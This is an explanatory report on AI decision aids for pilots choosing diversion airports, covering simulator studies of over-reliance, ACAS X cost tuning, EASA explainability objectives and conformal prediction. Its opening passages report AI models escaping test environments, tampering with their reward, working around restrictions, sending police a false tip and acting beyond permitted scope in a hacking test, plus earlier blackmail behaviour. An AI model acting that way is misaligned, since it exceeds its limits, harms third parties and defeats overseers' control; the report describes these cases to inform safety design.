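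In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's public models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as badly. This is good evidence that faulty rewards can cause much wider misbehaviour, though Anthropic does not consider them the only cause.

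Trained models also sometimes ignore or work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a browsing tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026).

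Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases but, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "did not rule out form submissions". Any list of prohibitions for a cockpit assistant could have a similar gap. For example, if the list prohibits changing the route but doesn't mention messages to the airline, the assistant might tell the airline about a diversion that the captain has not yet approved.

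The highest rate comes from a harder test, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking task, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. That rate does not transfer to an adviser that can only display text, but a tendency to persist could still matter there. If the weather report for A is missing, the adviser should tell the crew, but a persistent one might instead use a nearby airport's report and carry on.

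Newer training has reduced some of these problems. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail, but also describes new simulated jobs in which models still behaved in concerning ways.

### Thirty-six pilots, 36 laypeople and one small model

*Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, by De Morais, Giollo and colleagues, contains the most direct comparison of pilots' priorities with a language model's. The researchers gave six written scenarios to 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and Phi-3-Mini, a model small enough to run on a local computer. They had first trained the model further on Wikipedia, aviation texts and accident reports. The table shows how many people chose the option the researchers had classed as risky.

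| Risky option | Pilots | Laypeople | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | Chose it |
| Proceed despite the risk of a serious failure | 0% | 31% | Chose it |
| Continue through a storm that could damage the aircraft | 0% | 47% | Chose it |
| Try to rescue 30 more people, with a 50% chance of losing everyone | 0% | 18% | Chose it |
| Gamble, when the question describes deaths | 100% | 65% | Chose it |
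| Gamble, when the question describes lives saved | 43% | 47% | Did not |

In the rescue scenario, 20 people are already safe on board, and going back for 30 more saves 25 on average. The model chose the higher expected number, while every pilot protected the people already on board. In the last two rows, the model showed the well-known human tendency to take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. A tester who used only those two abstract questions could have concluded that the model decides much as people do. Its answers to the three operational questions suggested the opposite, and the extra training on aviation texts had evidently not given it the pilots' priorities.

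The study cannot show how language models in general would behave, because it covers one small model, several generations old, which answered six questions with almost no randomness. De Morais and colleagues describe the model as a single case and say they avoid statistical tests on it, but they also report significant differences between it and the pilots, with corrected p-values below 0.005. Comparing one answer with those of 36 pilots cannot produce p-values that low. If one respondent in 37 makes the risky choice, the probability that it is the model is 1 in 37, or 0.027, before any correction for testing six scenarios. The evidence for a difference between pilots and laypeople is much stronger.

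All of the pilots chose the gamble when the question described deaths, but fewer than half did when it described lives saved. A reward model fitted to such answers would learn the effect of the wording along with the pilots' values, so two survey teams that worded the question differently could produce different advisers from the same pilots.

De Morais and colleagues propose four remedies: feedback from pilots and engineers, who score how well the system respects safety taboos; written principles drawn from handbooks and regulations; absolute prohibitions that engineers can formally verify; and continuous testing by aviation experts who try to provoke bad advice. They tested none of these remedies. The feedback would probably help with the radar and the storm, where all 36 pilots agreed.

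### Pilots who state the goal themselves

Another approach is to ask the pilot for the goal during the flight. In the re-routing assistant from Bordeaux, the pilot picks a point on a triangle whose corners stand for passenger comfort, the airline's profitability and the pilot's own "cognitive comfort", meaning a manageable mental load. The point's position ranks the three goals, and the assistant looks for routes that suit that ranking. Safety is shown separately as a grey bar fixed at 100%, which indicates that every route on offer meets the safety conditions, including the legal minimum of fuel, and that no other goal can reduce them.

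*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* compares three versions with six airline pilots, who worked through a flight from Marseille to Munich on a mock-up:

- The Level 1B version offers three routes that best serve the first goal.
- The Level 2A version offers one route when the threat is minor, and three otherwise.
- The Level 2B version offers two routes. "Least negative impact" spreads the losses on the other two goals as evenly as possible, and "best compromise" weighs those losses against the gain on the first.

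Suppose two routes improve comfort equally. The first lowers the scores for the other two goals by 10 points each, and the second lowers them by 2 and 14. The first counts as having the least negative impact because its losses are equal, and the second counts as the better compromise because it loses 16 points in total instead of 20. A pilot would have to know these definitions to understand why the assistant offers both.

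The pilots found Level 1B the most useful, mainly because it gave them several options, although the researchers had expected more cooperative versions to support decisions better. The pilots decided fastest with Level 2A, possibly because they accepted its single route without looking for a better one. These findings are only indications, because the study used six pilots and a mock-up.

Stated goals avoid some of the weaknesses of preference training. The captain's priority applies to this flight, everyone can see it, and nobody has to average captains' preferences with dispatchers'. But each corner of the triangle represents a hidden formula that somebody else wrote. The pilots understood comfort and profitability well but had trouble with cognitive comfort, so they could have asked for one thing and received another. The triangle also has no corner for a sick passenger's medical care.

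### The cost function of ACAS X

Aviation already has a system that optimises a numerical statement of what people want. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry worldwide, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It follows a large collection of handwritten rules, and a few changes to them took nearly six years to develop and validate. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers write down costs and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation:

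Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a is an advisory (or none), c is the advisory's immediate cost, and the sum is the expected future cost if the system always picks the lowest-cost advisory afterwards. The results go into a table, which the aircraft's computer checks once a second.

The costs express the trade between safety and unwanted alerts. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. In some situation, an alert would cut the chance of a near-collision from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. It saves an expected cost of 2 for a price of 1, so the system issues it. If engineers raise the price of an alert to 3, the system stays silent. Pilots get fewer interruptions, and two more near-collisions occur in every 10,000 such encounters. (These numbers are invented, but the real costs work in the same way.)

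*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the developers chose the costs over nine rounds in 15 months. The first version was much safer than TCAS on paper but reversed its instructions nearly five times as often. In one simulated encounter, it switched between climb and descend ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The computer had minimized the costs it was given, but the cost of a reversal was too low. The developers raised the cost of a first reversal and prohibited any further ones by making their cost infinite.

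By the ninth round, ACAS X had reduced the risk of a near-collision by 59% compared with TCAS. It gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts and about two thirds fewer reversals. The paper gives two figures for the drop in overall alerts, 50% and 59%. However, ACAS X strengthened an earlier instruction 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest one that should work. The developers could explain this increase from the penalties they had set.

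The tuning resembles RLHF in some ways. Slides from the Federal Aviation Administration show software searching for good costs and pausing at intervals so that analysts can add their preferences. The important difference is that their preferences end up as a short list of named costs. An inspector can read the price of a reversal, change it and rerun the same encounters, which is impossible with a preference spread over billions of parameters. (For drones, researchers later compressed the ACAS Xu table into neural networks, which need their own verification.)

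A diversion adviser would be hard to build in the same way. Holland and colleagues defined failure precisely, as aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They also had a model of US air traffic built from nine months of radar data, and recordings of more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters. There is no comparable set of cases for diversions, and someone would have to decide how to weigh ten minutes' delay in a patient's care against ten minutes' less fuel.

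An explicit cost function also doesn't guarantee that the system fits its users. The early ACAS X logic assumed that pilots always respond to an alert in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots don't, and extend the method to account for uncertain pilot responses.

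## What pilots do with explanations

Pilots have only seconds to respond to a collision alert, but they have minutes to read a diversion adviser's reasons, question them and choose another airport. So even a faithful explanation helps only if pilots use it to tell good advice from bad. The evidence on this comes from small studies, most of which measured whether pilots liked or trusted a system. Few measured whether its explanations helped pilots catch an error.

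### Over-use and under-use

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and similar settings found that people both missed problems the automation had failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. If there is fog at airport A, the crew might never check the weather because no warning appeared, or might see a poor forecast and still go to A because the adviser ranked it first. Under-use is the opposite error, as when the captain rejects A only because he knows B.

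Under high workload, a pilot may accept the system's advice because checking it takes time, or ignore it because reading it takes time. Startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event such as a loud bang, makes this worse by briefly disrupting attention and reasoning.

An explanation can make pilots less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 of 100 diversions and that, without an explanation, pilots accept 80% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. A persuasive explanation raises these shares to 95% and 80%.

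| Out of 100 diversions | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 85.5 |
| Right advice rejected | 18 | 4.5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 | 2 |

In this invented case, the explanation prevents 13.5 rejections of right advice and causes three more acceptances of wrong advice. It does more good than harm only if accepting wrong advice is less than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Landing further from a hospital is bad for one patient, but arriving short of fuel at a fogbound airport endangers everyone on board. If a study measured only acceptance, the rise from 77% to 93.5% might look like a success.

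To count both errors, researchers have to deliberately give some wrong advice and know what people would have done without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with cadets and members of the public, not pilots. Participants classified an aircraft, received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and then kept or changed their answer. The same design would work for choosing diversion airports, but asking for a first answer makes people think for themselves before they see the advice, which could reduce over-use.

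### An airport the system should not have recommended

The most informative test with pilots comes from Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot worked alone through three emergencies in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

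- The baseline version showed only the table, and only once the emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as recommended.
- The continuous version was available from normal flight onwards. It highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red but recommended none.
- The combined version gave these hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

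The recommendation version explained its ranking with the same colours, which marked criteria that an airport barely met or failed to meet. A hand-tuned weighted sum produced the ranking, without machine learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sum included so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell what caused a particular recommendation.

In the third scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything missing from the table. Pilots who brought up traffic learned that Hanover was running out of capacity.

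| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided it for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as baseline pilots to choose Hanover without considering traffic. The effect is probably real (one-sided p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The increases for the continuous and combined versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.28). Six pilots with recommendations made this choice, compared with four with continuous support, but that difference could also easily be due to chance, so the study does not establish that hints are safer than recommendations.

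The evidence that recommendations stopped pilots from thinking about traffic is weaker than the evidence that they changed pilots' choices. Five baseline pilots cited traffic, compared with two who had recommendations. Chance would produce a gap like this about one time in six. Two other baseline pilots avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin for other reasons. Still, the two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

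The highlights also made a minor drawback look serious. Berlin had a slightly wet runway, which the system marked in red. Baseline pilots, who saw no highlights, either dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many pilots with highlights also judged the runway acceptable but found the red hard to ignore, and one said, "That's why I looked a bit at Hanover". The highlight was faithful, since the runway was wet and the system did count this against Berlin, but it still drew attention to Hanover, the worse airport.

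The study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, because no version gave recommendations without highlights. But it shows that pilots can have an explanation on the screen, know the system has limits, and still miss a factor it leaves out.

### Time to decide

The engine-failure scenario, on a flight from Geneva to London, gave the clearest results on speed. Pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster than baseline pilots, those with continuous support 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. The 85-second difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Nearly all the pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which was also the system's first recommendation, so deciding faster did not lead to worse choices.

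In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Recommendations alone saved no time. Pilots usually checked only the nearest airport, which they could do quickly with the plain table. The combined version was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone (p = 0.07). Many pilots using the combined version had already picked Casablanca for any urgent problem, so they needed the recommendation only as confirmation. Pilots without such a plan had to check the recommendation from the beginning.

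This suggests that much of an explanation's value comes from what pilots read before anything goes wrong, which EASA's timeliness objective allows for. But this benefit is easily lost. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, and by then some of what they had prepared no longer applied. Most pilots also had the wrong plan for the Hamburg closure, because they had prepared for an urgent landing nearby.

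The measured times probably leave out most of the effect of startle. Pilots learned of each emergency from a message on the simulator screen, after the researchers had told them the session was about diversions. A crew surprised by a real engine failure might read less of an explanation, but there is no way to estimate how much less from these data.

In the heart attack scenario, pilots also acted differently from what pilots had said beforehand. In a discussion before the experiment, four pilots said they would avoid Casablanca and fly to Faro or back to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. An adviser trained on the discussion would have learned a preference that most pilots did not act on.

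### What pilots want to know

Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked what the displayed values covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Most explainable AI techniques address the last two kinds of question. Defining each value in a label would answer the first kind without any analysis of the model.

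An earlier study, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern with two prototypes and three pilots. One prototype pointed out problems at each airport. The other ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set and coloured the table to show how well each airport met them. The second revealed more about how the system reached its result, but two of the three pilots found the first more transparent because it summarised what might go wrong at an airport. All three wanted to know where the information came from, and one suggested links to the flight's briefing documents.

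The same pilots refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust the system. The researchers asked them what they would do if the system had no information about a no-fly zone around the airport it rated best. One answered that a system with so much influence on his decisions must be able to recognise such things. Another said that if he had to worry about missing information, dealing with the system would occupy him more than making the decision himself. The pilots wanted a guarantee that they could trust the system, which no developer can give for a model that encounters unforeseen situations.

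Their position was not entirely consistent, since the two airline pilots also insisted that they never trust anything blindly. These statements may be compatible if pilots are willing to check individual facts but not to audit the system during a medical emergency. They would have to learn its limits beforehand, in training and on ordinary flights. That takes regular use, but one of the pilots recalled only four or five diversions in twelve years.

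One pilot interviewed by Storath and colleagues also imagined defending a decision in court with a screenshot from an officially certified system, which is a reason to follow the system's advice regardless of its quality. If other pilots think the same way, certification could increase over-use, because a pilot who rejected the advice would have to justify the decision alone. Three interviews are too few to show how common this view is.

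Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. The pilots wanted explanations mainly when a suggestion differed from what they expected. They worried more about clumsy automation, which helps when workload is low and gets in the way when it is high, for instance by raising alerts that no longer apply after a change of plan. They also insisted on having the final say. One objected to a design that would have physically prevented the aircraft from entering a forbidden area, and wanted a warning instead.

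NASA's studies of an emergency landing planner confirm that pilots ask for reasons when they get few. An early cockpit version had room only for two-letter codes, such as "CE" for a cloud ceiling close to the minimum. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) tested a later version with fuller explanations on a larger screen. Thirty-five airline pilots acted as ground operators who helped a lone pilot in the air. In 27% of trials, they did not understand the reason for the planner's first choice. One complained that the planner did not explain why it had not chosen the closest airport, which is a "Why A rather than B?" question.

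On 60% of trials, the pilots agreed that the planner had eased the burden of the emergency. However, the study provides little evidence about reliance, because its script required pilots to accept the top recommendation in the end. Pilots understood the choice on 73% of trials, but this may be due more to their own experience than to the explanations.

### Ratings of DLR's assistants

Pilots have generally liked DLR's diversion aids. Djartov and Würfel report that pilots found the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System helpful and valued the structure it gave their decisions. Ternus (2024) tested an interface for that system with 18 pilots in an A320 cockpit simulator. The pilots were willing to use it and rated its usability as good. The study also examined how explanatory details affected their trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

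In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz asked 14 pilots to rate the prototype's individual features. The pilots considered two A320 failures, a jammed rudder and the loss of one hydraulic system, over video calls and could not operate the prototype themselves. They rated most features favourably, but 13 of the 14 said the airport filter did not cover their airlines' operational needs, such as maintenance and ground handling.

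The pilots found the comparison view the least helpful feature, although it comes closest to answering "Why A rather than B?". For each criterion, its bars show how much better or worse each airport is than a chosen reference, scaled to the largest difference. Suppose B is the reference, A has 200 metres more spare runway than B, and a third airport has 1,000 metres more. A's bar would be a fifth of the full height. If the third airport dropped out, A's bar would rise to full height, even though A and B hadn't changed. Four pilots said this scaling made the bars harder to interpret, and most found the view complex and thought it would take some practice.

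An explanation that contrasts two airports may therefore be the right one and still fail because of how a designer draws it. Plain figures ("200 metres more spare runway than B") would avoid the scaling problem. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether any feature improved decisions, and because it avoided urgent failures, it cannot show how pilots would use the features under time pressure.

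### More trust and less checking

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinion in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and used a later NASA planner to divert six aircraft in each of six time-pressured scenarios. The planner gave its recommendation without an explanation, with the probability of landing at the first attempt, or with that probability and the reasons behind it.

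Trust was highest with the full explanation and lowest with none. Without an explanation, pilots looked up the underlying weather or approach charts for 62–65% of recommendations. When shown the probability, with or without reasons, they did so for 28–44%. They also looked at other airports less often for low-risk recommendations, in 37–38% of cases instead of 74%. For high-risk recommendations, they looked at other airports in about three quarters of cases, whatever the explanation.

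Once the probability was on the screen, showing the reasons made little or no difference to how much pilots checked. Pilots may have used the number to decide whether to look further, which is sensible if the number is right. Sadler and colleagues planted no wrong advice, and the planner's recommendation was always the best available by its own calculation. The pilots who checked less could therefore have been using their time well or starting to rely on the planner too much. According to the abstract, agreement with the planner also rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant.

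*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) leaves a similar question open. The study tested 11 expert air traffic controllers, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. None took part as a pilot. An algorithm proposed route changes to keep aircraft apart, and the controllers saw the solution either alone or with a heat map. Unlike the heat maps for camera systems, this one showed the routes the algorithm had tried, so controllers could see whether an aircraft might have turned left instead of right. Routes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart were green, and the others were red.

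| Measure | Effect of the heat map | p |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Higher, but not significantly | 0.070 |
| Expected benefit to own work | No clear effect | 0.620 |

The workload effect was small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the measurements. Brain activity that indicates less effort could mean that the map made the solution easier to understand, or that controllers thought less about whether the solution was right. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it included no wrong solutions.

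In interviews, the experts preferred the version without the map. They worried that the map would clutter the display, hide important information and narrow their attention. Participants generally thought it would be more useful for training and planning than for live control. In the questionnaires, however, the map's effect on willingness did not differ significantly between experts and students. Neither result is firm, because the study had only 21 participants and one measured scenario per version.

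### Tests with wrong advice

Some recent studies outside aviation do plant errors in the AI's suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople judged teaching situations with the help of an AI. When the AI showed only a label and it was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and laypeople about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Wrong suggestions also misled people when they came with written reasoning or highlighted text. The tutors' advantage over laypeople was not significant when the suggestion came with written reasoning alone, so expertise may offer less protection against a fluent argument.

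*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) uses a design that a simulator study could borrow. Thirty-five physicians and other clinicians worked through time-critical cases with no support, with information only, or with information and a recommendation that was sometimes deliberately wrong. This design separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the information. A cockpit version would also need a condition that gives the recommendation without its explanation, to show what the explanation adds.

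In aviation, the invented flap advice in Arnold and colleagues' Telluride simulation was an accidental test of this kind. The two pilots who consulted the assistant over-used it, and the other nine neglected it.

Repeated use may make over-reliance worse. In experiments for a thesis on decision support, Zhang found that lay users were especially prone to over-rely on AI when decisions were hard and after repeated use. A crew whose AI adviser has been right on 50 flights has good reason to stop checking it. Simulator studies will tend to miss this effect if they last only an afternoon or present errors far more often than they would occur in service.

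### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" as a way to avoid some of these problems. He argues that recommendations take control away from people and do not fit the way they make decisions. Instead of recommending an option and defending it, the system would help people weigh the options they are considering and leave the conclusion to them. If the captain with the sick passenger asked about B, the display would list the adequate runway and the good weather in its favour and the lack of a nearby hospital against it. If he asked about A, it would list three points in favour.

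Zhang and colleagues tested something close to Miller's proposal. Their continuous version covered half of it, showing only possible drawbacks and recommending nothing. Pilots accepted this version more readily than recommendations. All accepted the hints and highlights in principle, whereas 17 wanted recommendations or found them helpful and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. The researchers had expected the continuous version to be slower than recommendations, but it was not.

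The pilot data give less support to the hope that evidence alone prevents over-use. Four of the eight pilots with continuous support still went to Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one pilot who had no support. Adding the points in favour would not have helped, because Hanover had good ground connections to Hamburg and the system had no information about Hanover's main drawback. A list of evidence can seem more complete than a recommendation because it looks like the result of a thorough search.

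Urgency is another limit. In the heart attack scenario, many pilots considered only the first airport in the table, so few would have used a display that required them to compare evidence. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Miller's approach suits problems such as medical diagnosis, where the hard part is generating and testing hypotheses. For diversions, 30 of their 32 pilots named quick access to information as the main benefit.

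As a compromise, several pilots suggested that the system show its recommendation only after they have made their own decision. One compared this to good crew practice, in which the captain waits for the first officer to speak because the first officer is likely to agree with a choice the captain has already announced. Studies in other fields have found that such delays reduce over-use, but people dislike them and get no help while making their first decision.

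A less obvious risk of letting pilots adjust the system is that if they change the criteria until it recommends what they want, it no longer gives them a second opinion. Some pilots whose favourite airport was missing from the recommendations relaxed the criteria until it appeared, and took the result as confirmation. Relaxing the criteria can still be a sound way to correct one that does not matter on the day. The one pilot who could not get the system to recommend what he wanted went on to reconsider his decision.

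### What pilots' associations ask for

ECA and IFALPA oppose treating trust in AI as a branding exercise. They believe trust should come from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training, and that professionals should challenge a system's outputs when necessary. African Pilot (2026) summarises their central demand as AI that reinforces human judgment and never replaces it.

Their request for options instead of a fixed outcome is reasonable, but the Hanover result suggests that offering options is not enough. The recommendation version offered up to three airports, showed all the others in the same table and left the decision to the pilot, yet six of eight pilots chose the first airport on the list. A ranked list can work much like a directive, particularly when the top option is familiar and plausible.

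Challenging outputs also takes time, which the pilots in Storath's study did not want to spend during an emergency. Airlines could move much of this work into training by giving crews plausible but wrong recommendations in the simulator. Pilots would learn which factors the system tends to miss, and the airline would see how often its crews notice the errors.

### With one pilot on the flight deck

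Today a second pilot may catch what the first one misses. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes extended minimum crew operations, in which two pilots would still fly the take-off, climb, descent and landing. In cruise, one would rest while the other flew with an AI copilot. If that proved safe, aircraft designed for a single pilot from gate to gate might follow.

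Dao and colleagues name cost savings as the primary motive for these operations and a predicted pilot shortage as another. Paul and colleagues also cite growing air traffic, and note that neither concept is yet certified for large aircraft in Europe. Supporters can argue that assistants reduce workload and do not tire. Some pilots in the Hanover study thought AI could point out good but unfamiliar airports, or factors that people overlook under time pressure.

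Much of the research on cockpit assistants serves this goal. According to DLR, the DARWIN copilot is meant particularly for flights with fewer pilots. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits* (2025) describes simulator trials in which 14 airline pilots tried a virtual copilot and a remote one on the ground. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the AIR-DA simulator study should show how much an assistant can help when one person flies the aircraft, and how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

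During a diversion, a second pilot reduces two errors: looking only for information that supports the first idea, and fixing on one airport while overlooking the others. How much a second pilot helps depends on whether the two think independently. Suppose each pilot alone would miss the traffic at Hanover in 75% of cases, the rate among pilots given recommendations. If they reasoned independently, both would miss it in 56% of cases. If both started from the same recommendation, the figure could be as high as 75%. At the baseline rate of one in eight, two independent pilots would both miss it in fewer than 2% of cases. An adviser could therefore weaken the cross-check between pilots.

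Because Zhang and colleagues tested pilots one at a time, their results apply more directly to a lone pilot than to a present-day crew. A lone pilot has no colleague to ask about traffic, must fly while reading the explanation, and may have only the adviser for a second opinion. The resting pilot could return to help, but would first have to catch up. If reading the adviser's summary was the quickest way to do that, both pilots would again rely on the same screen.

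## Confidence estimates, operating limits and run-time monitors

If both pilots rely on the same screen, it has to show them when its advice is unreliable. Eight objectives in EASA's Issue 2 deal with this. EXP-04 to EXP-09 fall under explanations for engineers and investigators, and EXP-18 and EXP-19 fall under explanations for pilots.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Example for the airport adviser |
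|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | "80% chance that A stays above minima" |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs lie within the operational design domain, in range and distribution | Compare the flight with those in the training data |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs lie within performance limits | Reject a fuel prediction above the fuel now on board |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence is high enough | Flag a forecast below a set level |
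| EXP-08 | A record of what these checks found | Log each flag with its time |
| EXP-09 | Data that explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user | Log the airport data, the ranking and the crew's choice |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for handling the monitors' outputs | A checklist item for "outside operating domain" |
| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions | A warning before the aircraft turns towards A |

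None of the objectives states how much confidence is enough or how many errors a monitor may miss.

### Calibrated confidence

The function f only adds up yes-or-no inputs, so airport A's score of 0.9 is not a probability. The uncertainty is in the inputs, such as whether the weather at A will still be above minima on arrival. If a network estimates the probability that it will be as p, A's expected score is 0.3 + 0.6·p. If B's weather is certain, A's expected score exceeds B's 0.7 as long as p is above two thirds.

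A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen in 80% of cases. Suppose the network outputs 80% where the true figure is 60%. The adviser then gives A an expected score of 0.78 and recommends it, although the correct score of 0.66 would favour B. For a numerical output, such as the position of a runway corner, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* defines calibration as

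Pr(y ≤ q(ρ)) ≈ ρ for every ρ between 0 and 1

where y is the true value and q(ρ) is the value that, according to the model, y has a probability ρ of not exceeding.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Of the 100 typical airports used earlier, 90 have good weather, so a network that output "90%" for every airport would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a crew choose between them. Developers therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, meaning as definite as the evidence allows. Training can encourage both calibration and sharpness with the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the weather turns out good in 90% of similar cases, a forecast of 90% has an average loss of 0.33, while an overconfident forecast of 99% has an average loss of 0.47.

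The landing model in that paper learned its uncertainties this way. For each corner it outputs a position and a standard deviation, typically about one pixel. The standard deviations were slightly too small on validation images, and the paper suggests enlarging them by about 20%. It also warns that the model can be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. The confidence figure is therefore least dependable in unfamiliar conditions, when a crew would most need it. A confidence percentage that a language model writes in its answer also needs checking against outcomes.

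### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to an existing model without retraining it. Suppose a model predicts the fuel remaining on arrival, and developers want a lower limit that holds in 90% of cases (α = 0.1):

1. Collect n past flights that the model did not train on, say 99.
2. For each flight, calculate s = predicted fuel − actual fuel. A large s means that the prediction was too optimistic.
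3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up if necessary. Here k = 90. Call this error q̂ and suppose it is 150 kg.
4. On a new flight, subtract q̂ from the prediction. If the model predicts 2,400 kg, display "at least 2,250 kg".

The guarantee is

P(actual fuel ≥ predicted fuel − q̂) ≥ 1 − α

The 90% guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the new flight and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 flights is equally likely. The new flight's error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

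By the same formula, a stricter guarantee needs more calibration flights. Position k cannot exceed n, so α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration flights, the strongest possible guarantee is 99%. Limiting misses to one in a billion flights would take about a billion calibration flights, so conformal prediction alone cannot support the rates the FAA expects for catastrophic failures.

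*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies conformal prediction to the boxes that a detector draws around runways. The box must contain the whole runway, because the position calculation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. Two detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, which requires only that the box overlap the runway enough. Both scored about 1 out of 100 on a stricter version that also required the box to contain the whole runway.

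The researchers calculated a separate q̂ for each of the box's four sides at α/4, which keeps the total risk within α. With α = 0.3, this moved the sides outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average and raised the strict score to between 53 and 57. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74–77% of cases, above the 70% target. That target still allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway, and a higher one would require larger boxes, which can make the corner positions less accurate.

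### Good coverage on average, none in an emergency

The guarantee is an average over all flights. Suppose 5% of diversions involve a damaged aircraft and the fuel limit fails in every one of them:

| Type of diversion | Number | Fuel limit holds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 9,006 | 94.8% |
| Damaged aircraft | 500 | 0 | 0% |
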